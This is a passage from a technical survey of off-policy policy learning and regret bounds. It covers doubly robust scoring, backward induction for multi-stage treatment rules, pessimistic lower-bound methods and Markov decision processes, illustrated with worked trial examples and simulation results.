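Because the errors of the outcome model and the logging-probability model multiply, each model can be less accurate. If both have root mean square errors of order n^(−1/4), the bias is of order n^(−1/2), the same as ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 patients, for example, two errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is 1/√n. But if the outcome model never approaches the truth, the estimate is only as accurate as the estimated logging probabilities.

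### Cross-fitting

This calculation treats the fitted models as fixed, which is wrong if the data used to fit them include the patient being scored. A very flexible model could fit every reward exactly, leaving residuals of zero and no correction. Cross-fitting prevents this by dividing the trajectories into, say, five folds, fitting both models on four of them and scoring the fifth, then repeating until every trajectory has a score. Given the other folds, the models are fixed functions and the scores in the remaining fold are independent, so the ghost-sample argument applies to each fold.

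Athey and Wager use this to compare the estimated scores with the ideal scores that the true models would give. The difference has three parts:

- **Outcome noise times the error in the weights.** This averages zero given the other folds.
- **The outcome model's error times the randomness in who received treatment.** This also averages zero.
- **The product of the two models' errors.** This does not average zero, but choosing a different policy can only change the signs of its terms. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore bounds it for all policies at once.

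As long as the policy class does not grow too fast with n, using estimated models adds error of the same order for the whole class as for one policy. However, cross-fitting does not remove the upward bias that comes from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value.

### From the largest score to the typical one

The main theorem uses the largest value a score can take. For a choice between treating and not treating, Athey and Wager replace this maximum with the second moment, which is the average squared score. They work with the score of the treatment effect, Γ = Γ(treat) − Γ(do not treat). A policy's signed score is Γ for a patient it treats and −Γ for one it does not. The mean of the signed score, A(π), is the gain from following the policy instead of doing the opposite for every patient.

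Squaring removes the sign, so every policy has the same second moment, S. The variance of its signed score is therefore S − A(π)², and the best policies are the easiest to evaluate. To exploit this, the proof subtracts the best policy's gain, A★, from every signed score inside the Rademacher average. As with recentred match indicators, this leaves the average unchanged but alters the second moment that enters the upper bound:

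E[(signed score − A★)²] = S − A(π)² + (A★ − A(π))²

If S = 100 and A★ = 6, centring lowers the second moment to 64 for the best policy but raises it to 136 for a policy with no gain. Centring therefore helps only for policies close to the best, so the proof also uses slices, which are sets of policies whose regret is at most some λ. Regret is half the shortfall in A, so the slice with λ = 0.5 contains policies with gains between 5 and 6, and their centred second moment is at most 76.

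The argument then has three steps.

1. Dudley's chaining bounds the Rademacher average of a slice. The distance between two policies gives more weight to patients with large scores, and Bernstein's inequality handles each link. The largest score enters only through terms that vanish faster than n^(−1/2), provided extreme scores are rare enough.
2. Talagrand's inequality, which does for a supremum what Bernstein's does for a single average, replaces McDiarmid's. The deviation term then also depends on the variance.
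3. A bound for the whole class shows that the chosen policy rarely falls outside a slice of fixed width, so the slice determines the leading term of the regret.

The resulting theorem states that, for large enough n,

E[regret] ≤ C × √(d × S★ × (1 + ⌊log₄(S/S★)⌋) / n)

where d is the VC dimension, S★ is the smallest variance of a signed score in the class and C is a universal constant. Athey and Wager expect S★ to be at least S/4 unless treatment effects are very large compared with the noise. In that case centring and slicing at most halve the bound, and most of the improvement comes from replacing the largest score.

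### How much the model contributes

In a simple example, outcomes lie between 0 and 10 and average 5 for every patient, with a standard deviation of 1 and negligible treatment effects. The logging probability of treatment is 0.5 for 95% of patients and 0.1 for the rest. Kitagawa and Tetenov's earlier bound for plain weighting uses M/c, the largest outcome divided by the smallest probability. Athey and Wager note that their techniques would improve it to a version based on a second moment.

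| Method | Factor multiplying √(d/n) | Value in the example | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights, largest score | M/c | 100 | 2,300 |
| Plain weights, second moment | √E[Y²/(e(1 − e))] | 10.6 | 26 |
| Doubly robust scores, second moment | √E[σ²/(e(1 − e))] | 2.1 | 1 |

Here Y is the outcome, σ² is its variance given the history, and e is the probability of treatment. The second row improves on the first by using better inequalities, and the third improves on the second by adding the outcome model. The model helps a lot here because most of each outcome is predictable. If outcomes averaged zero for every patient, the last two rows would be the same.

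No method can improve much on the last row in the worst case. Athey and Wager prove a lower bound of about 0.33 × √(Sd/n) for problems in which treatment effects shrink like 1/√n. With the example's S of 4.4, d = 5 and 1,000 patients, this is about 0.05. The upper bound has the same form, but the proof's constant for the Rademacher average is at least 122, which gives a limit of 18, more than the whole range of outcomes. The theorem also does not specify how large n must be for the bound to hold, so it gives a rate but no guarantee for a particular dataset.

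Data from GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, show a smaller gain. The sample has 19,170 people in four counties, whose randomisation probabilities ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. Athey and Wager pooled the counties, so the learner had to estimate these probabilities from personal characteristics. They then evaluated depth-2 trees by cross-validation, using the true county probabilities. After subtracting an assumed cost of treatment, the gain A was $81 of quarterly income with doubly robust scores and $55 with weights alone. Each figure has a standard error of $28, so the comparison favours the outcome model but is inconclusive.

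### Several decisions, from the last to the first

With several stages, the outcome of an action depends on the policy's later choices, so searching over whole policies would require a new outcome model for every candidate. Sakaguchi avoids this by learning the decision rule for the last stage first and working backwards.

1. Estimate the logging probabilities at every stage and the expected reward at the last stage, using cross-fitting.
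2. Compute the last-stage scores and choose the rule with the highest average score.
3. Move back one stage. Take the reward there plus the predicted reward under the rule just learned, and regress the sum on the history and action. This is fitted Q-evaluation, and its result, Q̂ₜ(hₜ, a), predicts the total reward from stage t onwards.
4. Compute the scores for that stage, choose its rule, and repeat until the first stage.

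The score at stage t uses the score at stage t + 1 as part of its outcome:

Γ̂ₜ(a) = Q̂ₜ(hₜ, a) + [1(aₜ = a) / μ̂(a | hₜ)] × (rₜ + Γ̂ₜ₊₁(π̂ₜ₊₁(hₜ₊₁)) − Q̂ₜ(hₜ, a))

In the trial, suppose the second-stage model predicts 24 for AA, 16 for AB, 22 for BA and 14 for BB, each wrong by 1. Among patients who started with A, the second-stage scores average 25 for A and 15 for B. Among those who started with B, they average 23 and 13. The learner therefore gives A at the second visit in both groups. At the first visit, the predictions are 24 for A and 22 for B. An AA patient's second-stage score is 24 + 1/0.3 = 27.33, so the first-stage score for A is 24 + 3.33/0.5 = 30.7. Every other patient's first-stage score for A is 24, and the average over all patients is 25.

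The AA patient's score exceeds the prediction by 6.7, the cumulative weight 1/(0.5 × 0.3) times an error of 1. Plain weighting multiplies the same weight by a reward of 25.

### What the multi-stage theorem requires

Sakaguchi's theorem has four main conditions besides bounded outcomes:

- **Sequential ignorability.** This is the earlier condition that the recorded history contains whatever influenced both the actions and the outcomes.
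- **Overlap.** The minimum logging probability may differ from stage to stage, and cₜ is its value at stage t.
- **Correctly specified later stages.** From the second stage on, the class contains a rule that picks the best available action for every history.
- **Limited richness.** Hamming covering numbers must not grow too fast.

The fitted models must also be accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks like n^(−ρ). The outcome model has to meet this requirement for every possible sequence of later rules, because the learner chooses those rules with the same data. If the outcome model is wrong and the mean squared error of the inverse logging probabilities shrinks like n^(−1/2), then ρ is ½ and the theorem guarantees regret of order n^(−1/4). If ρ is 1 and the horizon is fixed, the guaranteed regret is of order n^(−1/2).

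When ρ is 1, the leading part of the regret bound is, up to a constant,

M × Σₜ Fₜ κₜ √(Gₜ/n)

where M is the width of the outcome range and κₜ is the covering-number integral for the rules from stage t onwards. The other two factors contain the logging probabilities:

F₁ = 1, and Fₜ = 2^(t−2) / (c₁ × … × cₜ₋₁) for later stages

Gₜ = 1 + 2/(cₜ × … × c_T) + 3 × Σₛ 1/(cₜ × … × cₛ), summed over s from t to T − 1

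Gₜ measures how much cumulative weights inflate the variance. Fₜ accounts for mistakes in later rules. The learner evaluates a second-stage rule on the patients in the log, but the final policy may send a different mix of patients to that stage. If only half the logged patients started with A and the policy starts everyone with A, a second-stage mistake confined to A patients lowers the average outcome twice as much under the policy as it does in the log. The powers of 2 accumulate as the proof carries errors back from stage to stage.

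Sakaguchi also bounds the regret of maximising over all stages jointly. That bound has no Fₜ and holds even if later stages are misspecified, but the joint search is much harder. If a coin toss chose between two actions at each stage, the factors, ignoring κₜ, are as follows.

| Decisions | Backward induction, Σ Fₜ√Gₜ | Joint search, √G₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 487 | 12.4 |
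| 10 | 496,000 | 71.5 |

To keep the bound constant, the sample size must grow like 2^T for joint search, the same rate as for plain weights with a variance-based inequality, and like 2^(4T) for backward induction, as in Peshkin and Shelton's bound. In simulations with linear rules, however, the two methods achieved similar values, so Fₜ probably overstates how much worse backward induction performs.

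An accurate outcome model does not reduce any of these factors. An intermediate step of the proof uses the actual second moment of the scores, which a good model would reduce, but the proof then replaces that moment with its worst case given M and the logging probabilities. In practice, analysts often raise very small estimated probabilities to a minimum value. Sakaguchi treats this as a way to stabilise the estimates, not as a substitute for overlap.

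### When the later rules are too simple

Backward induction can also miss the best policy however much data there is. Suppose two rewards in the trial change, so that AA gives 25, AB 15, BA 10 and BB 22, and the second-visit rule must give everyone the same treatment. Half the logged patients started with each treatment, so a second A averages 17.5 and a second B averages 18.5. The learner chooses B for the second visit, then B for the first, and ends with 22, although the policy class contains AA, which gives 25. If the second-visit rule could depend on the first treatment, the learner would choose A after A and B after B, and would then find AA.

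A richer class makes this failure less likely but increases κₜ. The theorem applies to a fixed class, so it gives no rate at which the class may grow with the data. The condition is less strict than it looks, because the later rules need only match the best action among those the class allows.

### Simulations

Sakaguchi compared three ways of using backward induction to learn trees for two decisions: an outcome model alone, weights alone, and doubly robust scores. The policy class is correctly specified in the first simulation design and too simple in the second. The third design uses data from a generative neural network trained on school records. The table gives the average regret over 500 simulated datasets.

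| Design | Patients or pupils | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly specified | 500 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Too simple | 500 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| | 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| School records | 500 | 4.26 | 5.83 | 2.92 |
| | 4,000 | 1.44 | 4.53 | 1.31 |

The doubly robust method had the lowest regret in every case. In the second design, more data did not help the outcome model alone, but the same class with corrected scores came close to its best policy. In the third, working backwards adds about 0.38 to the regret even with unlimited data. After subtracting this amount, the doubly robust regret falls by a factor of 2.7 as the sample grows eightfold, close to the 2.8 implied by the n^(−1/2) rate.

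The policy class can be the larger limitation. In the third design with 4,000 pupils, Q-learning achieved a value of 9.87, against 8.03 for the doubly robust trees. Q-learning picks the action with the highest predicted value and is not restricted to trees. In extra simulations, regret generally rose with longer horizons and weaker overlap.

### Class sizes in Tennessee

Project STAR was an experiment with class sizes in Tennessee schools. Sakaguchi used the records of 1,877 children who attended either a small class or a regular class with a full-time teaching aide in kindergarten. The two decisions were the class types in kindergarten and grade 1. The outcome was the grade 1 mathematics score, minus about 1.3 points for each year in a small class to account for its extra cost.

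The learned policy puts children eligible for free or reduced-price lunch in small kindergarten classes and the others in classes with an aide. In grade 1 it uses the kindergarten mathematics score and class type, for example moving children from aide classes to small ones if they scored 494 or less. On held-out folds, the policy gained an estimated 11.7 points over giving everyone an aide, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 18.5. It gained an estimated 3.2 points over giving everyone a small class, with an interval from −3.4 to 9.8, so the data do not show that adapting the class type improves on that simpler policy. Deeper trees for grade 1 gave nearly the same gains, 11.3 and 2.8 points.

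Overlap is limited in this application. The policy would change the class type of 49% of children between the two years, but only about 10% changed in the records. The estimate for those 49% therefore relies heavily on the outcome model and on the fewer than 200 children who switched. Those switches were not random, so the analysis has to assume that test scores and the other recorded variables account for them.

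### When to start or stop

Some problems involve only one decision, such as when to start a treatment that then continues. Sakaguchi handles these by restricting the policy class to rules that continue a treatment once it has begun. The overlap and correct-specification assumptions then need to hold only for actions that are still possible.

*Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2019) uses the structure more directly, by comparing every policy with never treating and splitting the difference into the effects of short delays. At each visit from the policy's starting time onwards, the method takes the value of starting now minus the value of starting at the next visit, given the history so far. The policy's gain over never treating is the sum of these differences, averaged over untreated histories. Suppose starting at visit 1, 2 or 3 gives a value of 10, 12 or 9, and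 never starting gives 5. A policy that starts at visit 2 then gains (12 − 9) + (9 − 5) = 7.

These differences are the same for every policy, and the policy determines only where the sum begins. The learner can therefore use one set of outcome models and doubly robust scores for the whole class. It can search over complete starting rules without backward induction or the condition that method places on later rules. Nie, Brunskill and Wager prove regret bounds that extend the results for one decision, without assuming that the latest state summarises the history.

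Fewer possible sequences can also mean smaller weights. Over ten visits, there are 11 possible times to start treatment, counting "never", compared with 1,024 sequences if doctors choose freely between two treatments at each visit. If doctors start treatment with probability 0.1 at each visit, the largest weight is 26, for starting at the tenth. But if that probability is 0.5, starting at the tenth visit has a weight of 1,024.

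## Can the bound be made narrower for policies the data cover well?

The main theorem gives every policy in the class the same width, and the worst-covered policy sets it. If the doctors in the two-visit trial had given BB to only one patient in 10,000, the range B would be 13/0.0001 = 130,000 instead of 166.7. The deviation term would then be 780 times as large for all four policies, even though the data on AA and BA would be as good as before. Several methods avoid this by giving each policy π its own width, U(π), and choosing the policy with the highest lower limit, V̂(π) − U(π). These widths affect which policy the learner picks, whereas in Athey and Wager's slices some policies are treated more favourably than others only inside the proof.

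### Clipped weights and the observed variance

In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) study single decisions, such as which advertisement to show. They clip every importance weight at a maximum W, so with W = 10 a weight of 100 counts as 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, clipping can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on the clipped value is also a lower bound on the true value.

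Write σ̂²(π) for the sample variance of the clipped terms min(w, W) × r, where r is the reward. For n ≥ 16, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √(18 σ̂²(π) Q/n) − 15WQ/(n − 1), with Q = ln(10N/δ)

N is a covering number, as in Dudley's integral, but with a stricter distance. Two functions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, count as close only if they differ by at most 1/n on every one of 2n records. The proof applies an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance instead of the unknown true variance.

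Q is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the ranking much and the learner can drop it. What remains is the objective

maximise V̂(π) − λ√(σ̂²(π)/n)

Swaminathan and Joachims call this counterfactual risk minimisation, and choose λ and W on held-out data. A policy that never chooses a logged action has an estimate and a variance of 0, so the method selects it if λ is so large that the penalty pushes every other policy's score below zero.

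Their algorithm, POEM, applies the objective to softmax policies. To test it, they trained a model on 5% of a labelled dataset, sampled labels from its predicted probabilities, and logged only how many were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs. "Weights alone" means clipped weights without the variance penalty, and the last column is for a model trained on all the correct labels.

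| Dataset | Logging policy | Weights alone, batch training | POEM, batch | Weights alone, stochastic training | POEM, stochastic | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 1.519 | 1.143 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 4.614 | 4.517 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 3.023 | 2.522 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 1.118 | 0.996 | 0.222 |

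The penalty helped in all eight comparisons, though the gain under batch training ranged from 22% on TMC to 0.3% on LYRL. Because λ was chosen by validation, the experiment supports the form of the penalty but not the constants in the theorem.

### Overfitting the logging probabilities

A rich policy class can raise its estimate without finding better actions. Suppose every patient in the trial has a reward of 1 whatever the treatment, so every policy has value 1, and suppose the class can treat each patient differently. For the earlier dataset of one AA, eight AB, eight BA and three BB patients, the policy that assigns each patient the treatments they received has an average weight of 3.62, so its estimated value is 3.62. Over all possible datasets, this estimate averages 4, the number of treatment sequences.

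If every reward is −1 instead, a policy that avoids every logged sequence gets the highest estimate, 0, although its true value is −1. The sign of the rewards therefore determines whether the learner favors or avoids the logged actions. Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, after the usual term for logging probabilities.

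Their remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights, which gives exactly 1 in the first example. They report that Norm-POEM, the version of POEM built on this estimate, consistently beat the plain one. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) applies the idea to deep networks. London and colleagues explain that optimising the self-normalised estimate is equivalent to optimising the plain one after subtracting a suitable constant from every reward. If all rewards are 1 and the constant is 1, every policy scores zero and there is nothing to exploit. London and colleagues found this shift critical in their boosting experiments. It conflicts with clipping, however, because clipping a negative reward raises the estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims's theorem therefore requires shifting the rewards the other way, until none is below zero.

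Dividing by the sum of the weights creates a different problem. If a policy matches the logged treatment for only one patient, and that patient happened to do well, the policy's estimated value is that patient's reward. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a severe form with continuous actions, where a policy can shift its probability beyond the range of logged actions. The sum of the weights then shrinks and the estimate rises, even though the policy has moved away from all the data.

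One safeguard is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which for a deterministic policy with equal weights is the number of matches. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of n. With two actions chosen by coin toss, this rule would typically reject any deterministic policy that makes seven or more decisions.

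*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues for an additive correction instead of dividing by the average weight. The simplest such estimate is b + (1/n) Σ w(r − b) for a constant b. It is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance because the weights have mean 1. If b is also fixed in advance, the terms are independent, unlike those of the self-normalised estimate.

### Regret that depends only on the best policy

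In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang prove how much a learner gains from maximising a lower limit. Suppose |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ U(π) for every policy at once, and let π̂ maximise V̂(π) − U(π). Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − U(π̂) ≥ V̂(π★) − U(π★) ≥ V(π★) − 2U(π★)

The regret is at most 2U(π★), twice the width for the best policy, whereas the ordinary learner's bound was twice the largest error in the class. The estimate for a badly covered policy may be far off, but its wide interval keeps the learner from choosing it. The same argument holds for any policy π in the class, so the learner's shortfall against π is at most 2U(π). If the best policy is rare in the data, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

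To build U(π), write eᵢ for the logging probability of the action that π would choose for patient i, and mᵢ for the match indicator. With K actions, Natarajan dimension d and rewards between 0 and 1, the width is β times the largest of three quantities:

- (1/n) √(Σ mᵢ/eᵢ²), which depends on the patients who matched
- (1/n) √(Σ 1/eᵢ), which depends only on the logging probabilities
- (1/n) (Σ 1/eᵢ³)^¼, a correction that is usually smaller

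The multiplier is β = 10√(2(d ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ))). If all the eᵢ are equal, the second quantity is one over the square root of the expected number of matches. The second quantity also covers policies that no patient followed. For those policies the first quantity is zero, which would wrongly imply certainty.

Jin and colleagues call the result a generalised empirical Bernstein inequality, and it contains no largest weight at all. In the earlier proof the largest weight entered through McDiarmid's inequality, after symmetrisation. Here symmetrisation does that work too:

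1. Divide each policy's error by its width before taking the supremum.
2. Draw a ghost action and a ghost reward for each patient, keeping the patient's history the same.
3. Toss a coin for each patient to decide whether to swap the real pair with the ghost pair. The swap leaves eᵢ unchanged, and also the sum Σ (mᵢ + m′ᵢ)²/eᵢ², where m′ᵢ is the ghost match.
4. Hold everything fixed except the coins. The difference between patient i's real and ghost scores is at most (mᵢ + m′ᵢ)/eᵢ, so by Hoeffding's inequality the signed sum exceeds t times the root of the sum in step 3 with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2).
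5. Count the action patterns, of which there are at most (nK²)^d, and add up the probabilities.

A huge weight increases both the signed sum and the divisor, so it does not make their ratio huge. The last two quantities in the width account for the ghost matches, which the analyst never sees. The remaining error comes from which histories were sampled and involves no weights.

If the logging policy gives the best policy's actions a probability of at least C, the regret is of order √(d/(Cn)), up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret below 0.12√(d/(Cn)) when d/(Cn) is at most 1.5. A version with a larger constant covers logging policies that change as the data arrive.

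The pessimistic guarantee has large constants. For the trial with a million patients, treated as one choice among four sequences, twice the width of AA is 8.6. Comparing with BA instead gives 7.7, which is 5.7 plus the 2 by which BA falls short of AA. The single-width bound was 3.8 with only 20,000 patients. But if one patient in 10,000 had received BB and AB had made up the difference, the deviation term of the single-width regret bound would be 353 with a million patients, and the pessimistic guarantee would still be 7.7.

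The simulations show the same pattern without the constants. When the best of five actions made up 90% of the records and the next best 1%, the ordinary learner often missed the best action and the pessimistic learner did not. When the best made up 10% and a close second 80%, both learners tended to miss the best, but the pessimistic one chose the close second. When all five actions were sampled equally, the two learners did equally well. In a harder design, where the logging rule alternated between favouring good and bad actions, a small penalty improved the results but a large one made them worse.

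### Paying for distance from a prior

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, avoid the supremum altogether. They treat a randomised policy as a distribution Q over deterministic rules: to act, draw a rule from Q and follow it. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes another distribution P, the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, measures how far the learned policy has moved from it. For any function φ of a rule,

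E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)]

This follows from Jensen's inequality. Because P does not depend on the data, it is enough to bound the last term for each rule separately and average over P. The divergence accounts for choosing Q after seeing the data. Bounds of this kind are called PAC-Bayes bounds.

London and Sandler raise any logging probability below c to c. With rewards between 0 and 1 and D = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ), every Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

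V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − √(2(1/c − V̂(Q))D/(c(n − 1))) − 2D/(c(n − 1))

The logging policy is a natural prior because it existed before the data. In the trial, the divergence from this prior is zero for the logging policy itself, ln(1/0.35) = 1.0 for BA, and ln(1/0.15) = 1.9 for AA. For softmax policies with Gaussian parameters of equal spread σ, the divergence is the squared distance between the parameters' means divided by 2σ², so even a model with a million parameters has a small penalty if its means stay close to those of the logging policy. This penalty outperformed the usual penalty on parameter size whenever the logging policy was better than uniform choice. It was competitive with the variance penalty and simpler to compute.

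The bound adapts less to coverage than this might suggest. With 2,000 patients, ln(n/δ) is 10.6, which is much larger than the differences in divergence, and the 1/c factors are the same for every policy. So the widths range only from 17.9 for the logging policy to 20.0 for BB.

### Newer ways to tame the weights

Later work mostly changes how the weights shrink. The table shows how five methods change the contribution of a single record with reward 1 when a deterministic policy chooses the logged action.

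| Method | Contribution | Logging probability 0.01 | Logging probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/μ | 100 | 2 |
| Clipping at c = 0.1 | 1/max(μ, c) | 10 | 2 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.5 | 1/μ^α | 10 | 1.4 |
| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.1 | 1/(μ + γ) | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, s = 0.1 | ln(1 + s/μ)/s | 24 | 1.8 |

Each method was introduced with its own bound and its own learning objective, so it was unclear which of the two had improved the results. In *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) derive one PAC-Bayes bound that covers plain weights and all of these methods except the logarithmic version. The standard methods performed well in that common setting. Aouali and colleagues also criticise one-sided bounds, because estimating every policy's value as zero gives a valid but useless lower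 bound. A regret guarantee therefore needs a two-sided bound. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) continues this work by optimising two-sided bounds directly, without a simplified penalty. It acknowledges that the bias and variance terms depend on the data, which makes it hard to state in advance how large the regret can be.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, get the narrowest bounds of the group, and for a single policy the proof is short. Let gᵢ = wᵢrᵢ, which is never negative and averages V(π). By independence, the product of the n factors (1 + s gᵢ) has mean (1 + sV)ⁿ. Markov's inequality limits the chance that the product exceeds (1 + sV)ⁿ/δ to at most δ. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ,

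(1/n) Σ ln(1 + s gᵢ)/s ≤ ln(1 + sV)/s + ln(1/δ)/(sn)

Solving for V gives a lower bound on V that contains no range, variance or covering number. For N policies, ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). For infinite classes, a slightly different estimate that is linear in the policy allows a PAC-Bayes version of the bound, with a divergence term added.

On a converted classification dataset with 256 records, this lower limit fell 36% short of the true value, compared with 92% for the empirical Bernstein bound with clipping. With 16,384 records, the shortfalls were 3.5% and 13.8%. In 110 selection problems, choosing the policy with the highest lower limit never led to a policy worse than the logging policy, while choosing by the plain or self-normalised estimate sometimes did. When the PAC-Bayes version was optimised on 200 learning problems, the bound guaranteed on average 26% of the possible improvement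 over the logging policy, and the learned policy achieved 37%.

### What each bound needs and costs

The next table gives each policy's width in the trial with 2,000 patients and δ = 0.05, assuming each sequence occurs exactly as often as expected. The calculation divides rewards by 25, then multiplies the resulting widths by 25.

| Bound | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width for the class | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
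| Swaminathan and Joachims, W = 6.7 | 23.0 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Jin and colleagues | 82 | 54 | 54 | 82 |
| London and Sandler, logging policy as prior | 19.3 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Sakhi and colleagues, s = 1/√n | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In this trial, only logarithmic smoothing gives a narrower bound than the single width. The largest weight is 6.7, which is too small for the other methods' finer treatment of variance to make up for constants such as 18, 15 and 10. Those methods are useful when some weights are in the hundreds or thousands.

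| Bound | What the analyst must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swaminathan and Joachims | Logging probabilities of the logged actions; a covering number for the guarantee | Clipping bias; the guarantee is lost once λ is tuned |
| Jin and colleagues | Logging probabilities of the actions each policy would choose; the Natarajan dimension | Large constants; a penalty that standard tree search cannot handle directly |
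| London and Sandler | Logging probabilities; a prior fixed before the data | Applies to randomised policies; depends on the cut-off c |
| Sakhi and colleagues | Logging probabilities; s fixed in advance; a prior for infinite classes | Needs rewards that are never negative, which rules out doubly robust scores |

Jin and colleagues work around the search problem by replacing the square roots with a sum over patients that is exact at the current policy, running the tree search, and repeating. They choose β by cross-validation. They leave open the case of unknown logging probabilities, which is harder because the data contain almost no evidence about probabilities close to zero.

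### From one decision to many

All four bounds are proved for a single decision, and both Jin and colleagues and Sakhi and colleagues name sequential problems as future work. But the proof for logarithmic smoothing assumes only that the records are independent and that the estimate is unbiased and never negative. It therefore holds for whole trajectories too, with gᵢ equal to the product of T ratios multiplied by the total reward. In the earlier example of 10,000 trajectories with ten coin-toss decisions and a true value of 1, setting s = 0.0015 gives a lower limit of about 0.4 in an average dataset. Bernstein's inequality gave 0.11, and McDiarmid's gave a limit far below zero. At fifteen decisions the lower limit is practically zero for any s, because most datasets contain no match.

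Methods for many stages apply the pessimism to a model of outcomes instead. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) uses backward induction but replaces each action's predicted reward with a lower limit on its expected reward. Suppose the lower limits at the trial's second visit are 20 for A after B but only 17 for A after A, because few patients had AA. The learner then chooses BA, losing 2.

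*POLAR* (2025) instead fits a model of how patients' histories evolve and subtracts a penalty from the reward where that model is uncertain. Its finite-sample bounds apply to the policy the algorithm returns, even when the data cover only some of the possible treatments. Both methods avoid multiplying weights across stages, but their guarantees depend on an adequate outcome model, which the weighted bounds do not need.

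## What changes when the next state depends only on the current state and action?

The bounds so far let the reward depend on a trajectory's whole history, which made exponential growth with the number of decisions unavoidable. In a Markov decision process, the decision maker takes an action a in a state s at each stage t, and the mean reward rₜ(s, a) and the probability of each next state, Pₜ(s′ | s, a), depend only on s and a. Earlier treatments matter only through the state in which they left the patient. The K^T lower bound relied on good and bad states looking the same, which cannot happen when the log records the state.

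The visit frequency dₜ^π(s, a) is the probability that a trajectory under policy π is in state s at stage t and takes action a there. Each stage's frequencies follow from those of the stage before:

dₜ₊₁^π(s′, a′) = π(a′ | s′) × Σ_{s,a} Pₜ(s′ | s, a) dₜ^π(s, a)

The value is a sum over stages, V(π) = Σₜ Σ_{s,a} dₜ^π(s, a) rₜ(s, a). To calculate it, an analyst needs to know how often patients reach each state, but not which sequence of treatments brought them there.

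### Weights on states

The value can also be written as an average over the logged data with one weight per stage:

V(π) = Σₜ E_μ[ dₜ^π(sₜ, aₜ) / dₜ^μ(sₜ, aₜ) × rₜ ]

Each weight is a ratio of two visit frequencies, whereas the earlier method used a product of T ratios. If d_m is the smallest positive visit frequency of any state-action pair in the log, no weight can exceed 1/d_m.

Suppose a patient is either well or ill at each of ten visits, and a coin toss at each visit assigns treatment A or B. A well patient is still well at the next visit with probability 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B. An ill patient recovers by the next visit with probability 0.5 after A and 0.2 after B. Half the patients start well, and each visit where a patient is well adds 0.1 to the reward. The policy "always A" then has value 0.78. Its trajectory weight is 1,024 for the one patient in 1,024 who received A every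 time, and zero for everyone else. Its state weights never exceed 2.9, and at each visit they use data from the patients who received A, about half the total.

The improvement depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the recorded state contains everything that matters for the future. Suppose an analyst of the two-visit trial treats all patients at the second visit as being in the same state, whatever their first treatment was. Patients whose second treatment was A had an average reward of 23.6, so the estimate is 23.6 for both AA and BA, but the true values are 25 for AA and 23 for BA. Adding the first treatment to the state corrects this error, while collecting more data does not.

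Second, the log must visit every relevant state often enough. An analyst can always satisfy the first condition by treating the whole history as the state. But with ten decisions made by coin toss, each complete history then has a frequency of at most 1/1,024, so the exponential factor returns through d_m. The Markov assumption therefore helps when a short summary of the history is sufficient.

### The plug-in estimate

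Yin and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and estimate the whole process from the log:

1. For every stage, state and action, count the logged visits.
2. Estimate each transition probability by the share of those visits that led to the next state in question, and each mean reward by the average reward. If there were no visits, set both to zero.
3. Starting from the observed distribution of first states, calculate the visit frequencies of π with the estimated probabilities.
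4. Multiply the frequencies by the estimated rewards and add them up.

In this setting, the result equals an importance-weighted estimate that uses the estimated frequencies as state weights. In the ten-visit example with 10,000 patients, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.0025, compared with 0.26 for trajectory weights. The same estimated model can be used to evaluate every policy. Value iteration easily finds the best policy in that model by working backwards from the last stage and picking the best action in each state.

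### Where the error comes from

An error in the visit frequencies at stage t + 1 has two sources. The estimated transition probabilities may be wrong, or the frequencies at stage t may have been wrong already. The true process carries the second kind forward unchanged, so one can follow each new error to the end of the trajectory and add up the rewards it affects. Write Vₜ(s) for the expected reward from stage t onwards when the process is in state s and π makes the decisions. If the mean rewards are known, then

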